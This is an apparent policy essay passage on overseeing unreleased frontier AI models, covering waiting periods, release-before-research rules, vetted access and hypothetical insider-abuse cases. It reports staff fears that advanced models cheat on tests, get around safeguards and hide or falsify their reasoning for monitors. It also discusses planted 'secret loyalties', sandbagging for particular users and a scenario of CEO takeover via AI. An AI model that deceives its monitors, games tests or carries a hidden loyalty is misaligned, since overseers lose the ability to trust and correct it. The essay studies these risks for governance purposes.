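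The democratic argument for the ruling is that people who enforce the law should answer to someone voters can remove. But the ruling makes a new AI commission a much weaker safeguard than it would have been two years ago. A commissioner who opened an investigation into the president's favorite AI company could be fired the next day, and the other commissioners would notice. A commission can also get very close to the White House. Ferguson, for example, runs an agency that is investigating AI companies while sitting on a task force that reports to the chief of staff. The Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case, so an AI commission probably couldn't expect the same protection.

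Congress can still create bodies that the president can't dismiss, such as the Government Accountability Office, whose head only Congress can remove. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. So a federal office that is safe from the president can investigate a company, but it's now very hard to also give it the power to stop one. State regulators aren't affected, because the president has never been able to dismiss them.

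### Limits in an emergency

The main objection to these limits is that they would slow the government down when it has to move fast. If foreign spies were copying a model, or a model were attacking hospitals, officials would have only hours to act. The Center for American Progress, though very critical of the administration, accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily.

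The objection is much stronger against some limits than others. Most of the limits restrict what officials do with a model or a report for their own purposes, and would barely delay an order to stop a model.

| Safeguard | Delay in stopping a dangerous model | Delay in the government's own use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate testers | None, if testers can send warnings directly | Some, while another agency runs the tests |
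| Limited purposes | None | Blocks uses the law doesn't list |
| Published rules | None | Little |
| Judicial review | None, if judges review the order afterwards | Little |
| Deadlines | None at first, but officials must justify a renewal | None |
| Approval by Congress | None, as it doesn't apply to stop orders | Months or longer |
| Several recipients | Minutes | None |
| Allied observers | None, if they have no veto | None |

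The difficult case is an emergency in which the government itself needs to use AI. After a terrorist attack, for example, officials might want to search Americans' records with a system that Congress hasn't approved. A reasonable law would let them do so for two weeks, provided they told Congress at once and kept complete logs.

Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, however. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto that, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. An emergency exception for AI should instead expire on a fixed date unless Congress votes to extend it.

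## Deciding whether to share the models as well as the information

Reports, audits and court cases all leave the model with the company. Even if they worked perfectly, outsiders would only have a description of a tool that only insiders could use. Forethought considers that imbalance dangerous in itself, because people with similar capabilities can keep one another in check. It therefore wants companies to share the capabilities as well as the facts about them.

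### A different circle for each capability

If exclusive access were the only danger, Forethought would have companies make every capability public. Since some would also help terrorists or hostile states, it proposes a different circle of users for each kind:

- **Strategy:** the public, where possible. If that would cause too much misuse or disruption, the company's staff and board, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments should still have access.
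- **Hacking:** first the people who secure critical systems, especially at AI companies and in the military. Several parties should watch how they use it, in case someone exploits a flaw instead of repairing it.
- **AI research:** the company's staff and its auditors, so that nobody can build a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect.
- **Weapons development:** no wide sharing, but several government bodies should oversee the work.

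Forethought's firmest recommendation is that no single actor should have sole access to a capability. Adding a few holders greatly reduces the risk of a coup and raises the risk of theft by much less. With four holders, a plotter among them faces three comparable opponents instead of none. If each organization with access to a model has a 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the annual risk of theft is 2% with one holder, about 8% with four, and 87% with a hundred.

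Forethought points out that blocking everyone's access to a capability is safe only if the safeguards are impossible to get around, because the first person to defeat them would become the only one with access.

A single general-purpose model may have all four capabilities, so a company can't share its strategic ability while withholding its hacking ability without a filter, like the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos. Filters block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. Harmful strategy requests are especially hard to filter out because planning a product launch and planning a campaign against a senator take much the same skills.

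Access is also of little use without compute. An opposition party with an ordinary subscription could run a few agents, while an executive who controlled 2,000 chips could run thousands. To give auditors or legislators anything like equal capability, someone would have to pay for their chips too.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

The proposals of late 2026 concern one particular use of new models, *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the proposal, which would work in three steps:

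1. A company trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities.
2. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, it can't use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models.
3. A qualified agency can lengthen the wait substantially if it sees reason to.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. It will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) describes the difference between 14 and 60 days as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

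A waiting period would slow progress by a few months at most. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Both sets of estimates come from AI Futures Project models, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the figures are.

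A wait would therefore slow the growth of a company's lead, but it wouldn't give anyone outside the company a better model. It would also restrict only one kind of use, so an executive could still ask the new model for stock tips on the day it finished training.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

Two days after Amodei's essay, the podcaster Patel (2026) proposed an amendment in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. The rule would apply to the whole industry, and a company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days.

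Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and needs 60 days to make it safe for customers, so it releases the model on 2 March. The table shows when its staff could start using the model under each proposal.

| Rule | To build the next model | For anything else | To build the next model, if the company never releases this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 January | 1 January | 1 January |
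| Anthropic's trial | 15 January | 1 January | 15 January |
| Amodei's proposal | 2 March to 1 April | 1 January | 2 March to 1 April |
| Patel's amendment | 31 May | 1 January | Never |

Patel's rule would make a secret model much less valuable. A company that kept its best model to itself could no longer use it to get further ahead, which is the main commercial reason to hold one back. Under the amendment, Anthropic's staff would have had to stop using the unreleased Model 2 for any work that improved later models.

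Without such a rule, Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't help a company's own research, such as building filters, arranging secure hosting with cloud companies and training the model to make slides. The public might also turn against companies if every release threatened more jobs, while internal research would attract less anger. Income from customers matters less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first.

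Some evidence suggests that this shift has begun. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage from Patel's essay that cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. The firm estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. It also estimates that training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude take up more than 70% of the company's compute. A compute report would replace these estimates with real figures.

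A week before Patel, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* suggested a simpler rule, under which companies could use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton compared the internal and public models in METR's study of Anthropic from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about five points on a general capability index. The average rose to 5.4 points after Brinton allowed for the period when Fable was off the market. An order that withdraws a model from customers but not from most of the company's staff therefore increases the insiders' advantage, even if officials have good reasons for it.

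Under Patel's rule, an order that blocked a release would also stop the company from using the model for research. That would be useful in an emergency, but it would give officials even more leverage over a company they disliked.

#### What insiders would keep

In the example, staff would still have 60 days of exclusive access to the model for every purpose except building its successor, including trading on its forecasts. Legislators could ban all internal use before release, but the company has to use a model to test it, and a dishonest executive could call almost anything a test.

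The public version would also be weaker. Patel would let companies block help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and thinks released models might reasonably refuse to do frontier AI research. In the essay's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own research only if Fable were on sale. Customers could then plan and persuade almost as well as insiders, but insiders would keep the strongest hacking and AI research capabilities.

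Officials would also need usage logs to enforce the rule. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training software is arguably using it to build the next one, and without the logs nobody outside the company would know which model had fixed the bug.

In September, Gold (2026) proposed a different law in *An open letter to Dario*. Companies would have to release the weights of any model they offer to the public, so that anyone could run it. Internal and research models would be exempt. The law would permanently end exclusive control of released models, since companies can't recall files that people have already downloaded. But it would also give companies a strong reason not to release their best models at all, which could widen the gap that Patel wants to close.

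### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Some employees would reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others would stop training new ones. They disagree about whether better safety techniques could solve the problem.

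Mills gives two reasons for the concern. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating, including by getting around safeguards. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

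OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. In these replies, neither company commits to releasing its best models or to giving up its own use of them.

The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how widely staff share these fears. The two reasons the sources gave also count against internal use. A model that deceives its monitors can do so in the company's own data center, where it may be writing its successor's code. Patel argues that if a company must solve a problem before selling a model, it must also solve it before trusting the model with that job.

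That argument is convincing for models that misbehave on their own, but less so for misuse by customers. If one user in ten million wants help with a biological weapon, a product with a billion users has about a hundred such users, while a company with 5,000 employees probably has none. A model could therefore be too dangerous to sell but still acceptable for a small, closely watched group of staff to use.

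A trouble-free release wouldn't prove much about research use either. AdamYedidia finds most of Patel's essay persuasive but doubts Patel on this point. A model with a secret loyalty could behave perfectly for customers, and customers would be using a version with safeguards that the research version lacked.

Some critics think companies exaggerate the danger. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, complains that Anthropic treated Mythos as too dangerous for the public and then sold it with guardrails added, much as OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and later released it. RubicOnline (2026), a student news site, describes a test in which the security firm AISLE gave eight small, cheap models the software flaws that Anthropic had announced, and all eight detected them. Confirming a known flaw is much easier than finding it in a large program, so the test doesn't show that Mythos was ordinary.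 But these cases suggest that "too dangerous" often means "not yet safe enough", which is a better reason to delay a release than to cancel it.

### Choosing the outsiders

A company can give selected outsiders access to a model instead of releasing it publicly or keeping it completely secret. Anthropic did this in its early access program for Mythos Preview, which closely matches Forethought's advice on hacking.

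Mills reports that some people want a more restrictive arrangement, in which the leading companies would keep frontier models in-house and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. Customers would get the model's results on subjects the company chose. This would protect the public from the model, but the company would keep the general-purpose version and decide which industries to serve and which to enter itself.

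When only selected people get access to a model, a lot depends on who selects them. A company will tend to choose paying customers and friendly researchers, and can drop a critic without giving a reason. Government officials could likewise favor their political allies.

Regulators have handled similar problems by setting public criteria. In the United States, laboratories that work with the most dangerous germs must register with the federal government, and the FBI checks the background of everyone who handles them. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, national regulators decide which researchers may study the internal data of large online platforms. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests. The platform can ask to amend a request but doesn't choose the researchers.

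A law on AI models could combine these approaches. The Commerce Department could check applicants for security risks, and the senior member from each party on a joint committee of Congress could nominate a fixed number of them, so that neither party could keep the other out. Publishing the list of approved users would expose obvious favoritism, although the military and the operators of power grids might need to stay off it.

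Vetted users would still depend on the company, because they would normally reach the model through its servers. A senator's staff using the model to prepare questions for the company's chief executive would be sending those questions to the company. The contract should bar the company from reading vetted users' sessions, perhaps by having someone outside the company hold the key to the records. An embedded evaluator should also check that outsiders get the same version of the model as the company's own staff. The company could slow the model down or train it to do worse work for particular users, who would have little to compare it with.

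### When information can replace access

Whether outsiders need the model itself depends on how an insider would use it to gain an advantage. If the scheme is illegal and would fail once officials knew about it, officials need only evidence and the authority to act. Examples include an engineer selling a software flaw and an executive secretly designing weapons without the required licenses. Giving the public the same model would let more people do these things. For weapons in particular, letting officials see and stop the work is better than giving outsiders the model.

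Giving officials information does much less to counter a lawful advantage. A company that trades on its model's forecasts of public events can tell officials everything and still beat the market, because rival traders don't have the forecasts. A campaign planned by a hidden model works just as well after officials have read the logs. Opponents who had the same model could at least plan a defense, so visibility without access gives weaker protection.

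In cybersecurity, a company can sometimes share a model's findings instead of the model. A hospital can fix its software without Mythos if the company reports the flaw and allows time for the repair. This works if the company searches the hospital's software and reports everything it finds. If the company has no reason to search there, or if someone withholds some flaws for later use, the hospital's defenders need a comparable model to search for themselves.

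Auditors checking for secret loyalties need access to strong models as well as information, because a weaker model may not recognize what a stronger one has hidden. They shouldn't rely on the suspect company's own model, since it might share the loyalty. Forethought suggests that several companies with similar capabilities could deploy models that monitor one another. That would require their capabilities to stay similar, and a company that pulled far ahead would be the hardest to check and the most important to check.

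The length of the exclusive period matters too. If a company releases a similar model two or three months later, officials only have to watch for abuse until then, after which competitors and critics can examine the released model themselves. If the company never releases one, which was Anthropic's plan for Model 2, officials have to keep watching for as long as its staff use the model.

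## Testing the arrangement on two invented cases

No country has yet combined logs, reports, auditors and enforcement into one system for watching unreleased models, so nobody knows how often such a system would catch an abuse. One way to judge it in advance is to invent an abuse and follow it through each stage. A podcast from Lawfare, a national security site, calls this "scenario scrutiny" and credits the term to the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about very fast AI progress.

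The probabilities in the two hypothetical cases below are guesses. The cases can't show how often abuses would be caught, but they can show which weaknesses matter most. Both assume stronger rules than any now in force. The company must log all internal use of unreleased models, and every quarter it must tell the Commerce Department who used them without the normal safeguards. Embedded evaluators check the reports against the logs.

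### Hypothetical case one: an executive alone

From January to June, an executive at a large AI company uses an unreleased model in the evenings. The model picks trades that earn the executive $20 million. It also plans the campaign of a Senate candidate who opposes regulating the company, and the candidate wins a primary in late June.

Five things have to happen for anyone to stop or punish this:

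1. **The abuse leaves a trace (0.5).** A few agents use too little computing power to show up in a compute report, so everything depends on the usage log. The executive may have an account that the log doesn't cover.
2. **The company reports it (0.6).** The staff who write the quarterly report work for the executive and might leave the sessions out.
3. **Someone verifies the report (0.7).** An evaluator has to open the sessions and notice that "market research" means stock tips.
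4. **The recipient understands it (0.5).** An official has to connect the questions in the log with trades in a private brokerage account.
5. **Someone with authority acts in time (0.3).** The official has to pass the evidence to an agency that can use it, before it's too late to matter.

Each number is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones have. The chance that all five succeed is their product, 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 3%. Under the rules in force in December 2026, the company wouldn't have to report any of this, so the second number would be close to zero.

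The chain is also slow. The report on January to March might arrive in mid-April. If the company then takes two weeks to answer questions, as Anthropic did with Representative Casar, and the evaluators need eleven weeks, as METR did for its first assessment, officials will have their answer in mid-July, after the primary.

### Which link to strengthen

The table shows what happens if one link improves to 0.9 and the others stay the same.

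| Improved link | Chance that the chain holds |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Trace | 6% |
| Report | 5% |
| Verification | 4% |
| Understanding | 6% |
| Action in time | 9% |

Doubling any of the five numbers doubles the result. The last link matters most here only because it is the weakest and has the most room to improve. A log that executives can't switch off may be a better place to start, since it nearly doubles the result and would probably be cheaper and easier to get than a new enforcement law.

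The 0.3 for the last link averages two very different cases. Secretly trading on the company's model is probably illegal, securities regulators can pursue it, and acting late does little harm because a court can still take back the profits, so the chance of effective action might be 0.5. The chance might be only 0.1 for the campaign. Lending the model to a candidate could be an illegal corporate contribution, but the Federal Election Commission can't open an investigation unless four of its six members agree, and a fine after the election wouldn't change the result.

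With these numbers, the chain holds 5% of the time for the trading and 1% for the campaign. If very good visibility raised each of the first four links to roughly 0.9, the trading figure would rise to 33%, above the 25% at which the maximum penalty for insider trading deters a calculating executive. The campaign figure would rise only to 7%. If the executive never spoke to the candidate and paid personally for advertisements that the model had designed, the campaign would probably be legal. The last number would then be zero, and better visibility would not raise the result.

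These gains are probably overestimates, because an executive who knew that the logs were good would look for a way around them. A second route to discovery helps with that. Stix and colleagues recommend a "Swiss cheese-style" defense, which stacks several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. If a colleague has a 5% chance of noticing the abuse and successfully reporting it, independently of the logs, the combined chance is 1 − (0.97 × 0.95), or about 8%. That is more than any single improvement to the first four links achieves.

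### Hypothetical case two: the executive and the president

Suppose the president is in on the scheme. The executive uses the model to plan campaigns for the president's party, the government drops an antitrust case against the company, and the executive keeps trading.

The log still works, but the White House can now call the sessions a classified national security project, which gives the company an excuse to leave them out of its report. Forethought expects that heads of state could demand access to the best models on these grounds, and that employees would find it hard to stop them. The president may even be able to order the company to provide access. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts for national defense.

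Verification is weaker too, because the embedded evaluators may not have clearance for a classified project and the government's own testers work for the president. The last link almost disappears, because the Commerce Secretary would have to act against the president.

| Link | Executive alone | Executive and president | The same, if Congress also gets the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
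| Report | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Verification | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Understanding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Action in time | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Whole chain | 3% | 0.03% | 1% |

The chain is about a hundred times less likely to hold when the president is involved. Better visibility would barely help, because even with four perfect links the chain would have only a 2% chance of holding as long as the Commerce Department was the only recipient.

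A joint committee of Congress with its own technical staff improves the odds. Its opposition members want to find this kind of abuse, and its staff can examine a classified project without the president's permission if the law allows it. The committee can publish its conclusions before the election, though it can't switch the model off. For a campaign, publication is often the remedy that matters. The committee can also send evidence to state attorneys general, whose cases a president can't end with a pardon. The committee brings the chance back to about 1%, and with four perfect links it would reach 20%.

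The committee could still misread what it gets. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that offices in every branch of government rely on the same few companies' models. If the committee's staff used the suspect company's model to summarize the logs, the summary might leave out the most important sessions.

### What games and scenarios have tested

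Tabletop exercises could replace some of these guesses with observations. In an exercise, people play officials and company leaders in an invented crisis and see where their plans fail. No published exercise seems to have tested either case.

The research organization RAND has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*, but those it has reported on in detail concern other dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts, about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarize another RAND series, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads a discussion and the players recommend a course of action to the president. This format suits most crises, but it assumes that the president is trying to solve the problem.

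Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relays an Axios report that senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them after a disaster, most likely a cyberattack.

Pace is another problem. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an exercise based on *AI 2027* in which a dozen players took roles such as the US president, the president's chief of staff and a rogue AI. Each half-hour round represented a few months. An executive's six months of private trading would fit into a round or two, so the players would probably never hear of it.

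#### A chief executive who succeeds

The closest published scenario is the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. It is a story, so it shows how safeguards might fail but not how often. The chief executive has a model that refuses nothing and keeps no logs, and uses it to give the company's later models a secret loyalty. The government creates an oversight committee only after the loyalty is in place. Rival chief executives then demand and get an audit, but their weaker AI systems find nothing, and officials attribute the rivals' remaining doubts to envy.

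The first link in the chain fails because nobody logs the chief executive's sessions. Verification also fails when officials finally look. The AI Futures Project concludes that governments should require transparency early, and that companies need tamper-proof oversight of all employees before AI systems can hide their goals. It also suggests that no single person or AI should understand the whole monitoring system.

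Its team members guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI systems don't take over by themselves. The scenario draws heavily on Forethought's work, so the two don't independently confirm each other. It also assumes that developers can reliably give an AI the goals they want while nobody else can check what those goals are, and the team admits these assumptions are in some tension. A real plotter would have the same trouble checking the AI's goals as the auditors, and couldn't be sure whether it was loyal or only pretending.

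A short scenario from Forethought is closer to the second case. In it, the head of a government AI project gives the country's military systems a secret loyalty, which outside testers can't detect because the project is so far ahead of everyone else. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Even in its more hopeful ending, a committee of company chiefs and government officials controls the most powerful AI systems. A guest on Lawfare's podcast singled out the president among the committee's members. The AI Futures Project calls the committee's concentration of power less than desirable.

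#### An uncooperative president

The best evidence about a head of government who abuses power comes from five simulations of a second Trump administration, which weren't about AI. The Democracy Futures Project ran them in May and June 2024, hosted by the Brennan Center for Justice. Almost 200 people took part, including former officials from Trump's first administration, former members of Congress from both parties and retired generals. Rosa Brooks, one of the project's leaders, described the results in The Bulwark's *Democracy Will Suffer a Relatively Quiet Death. We Simulated It* and The New Republic's *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring*.

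Lawsuits did little in the simulations because they were slow and the courts mostly let the administration go ahead. Opposition groups failed to coordinate, and business leaders and career officials largely kept quiet to protect their profits or jobs. Government employees did slow the president down by repeatedly asking about budgets, logistics and legal authority, as did governors from both parties in one exercise, who resisted when the president tried to take control of their National Guard units.

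The players were acting out their own expectations, and the organizers had set out to study threats to democracy, so the results may be too gloomy. In reality, Anthropic won one of its two court cases against the Pentagon. But the finding about government employees matters for the second invented case, because AI models that took over their work wouldn't necessarily ask the same questions.

Companies would also weigh their own interests. Since 2025 a group called the Atoll Society has run a game about a disputed 2028 presidential election, and it had played the game 30 times by August 2026. Reason's *I played a game simulating the aftermath of the 2028 election* (2026) describes a team of "Capitalists" who seek only profit. If one political side wins, they might get favorable treatment or lose their property. An AI executive deciding whether to help a president would face a similar choice.

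#### Planting a fake abuse

The best way to measure the chain would be to test it with fake abuses. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government fund regular exercises in which experts try to tamper with AI systems at the leading companies. It bases these on Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The team found the defenses inadequate.

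The same approach would work for misuse by insiders. With the board's approval, a tester could run fake trading and campaign sessions on an unreleased model without telling the people who monitor it. If the chain catches about 3% of abuses, there would be a roughly 53% chance that all of 20 fake ones went unnoticed, and the tester would learn little about where the problem was. The tester would learn much more by testing each link separately. For example, if the first link works half the time, about ten of the 20 sessions should appear in the log, and an auditor could find out why the others didn't.

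A government that was part of the abuse wouldn't run this test honestly, so Congress's technical staff should be able to run it too.

### Signs that a real system is failing

Officials can't count the abuses they miss, but they can watch for warning signs, and journalists and the public can see some of them too:

- News of an abuse comes from journalists, leaks or victims before it appears in any report.
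- For a year or more, no company reports an unlogged account or a use it can't explain. Large computer systems always have some errors, so a perfect record suggests that nobody is looking.
- Officials never ask for the log entries behind a figure.
- Evaluators have to accept more redactions, or employees need permission to talk to them.
- A growing share of internal use is labeled as classified government work that Congress can't examine.
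- Congress gets the reports later than the Commerce Department, or in a shorter version.
- Tests with fake abuses stop, or the companies know the dates in advance.
- Penalties fall mostly on companies that have criticized the administration.
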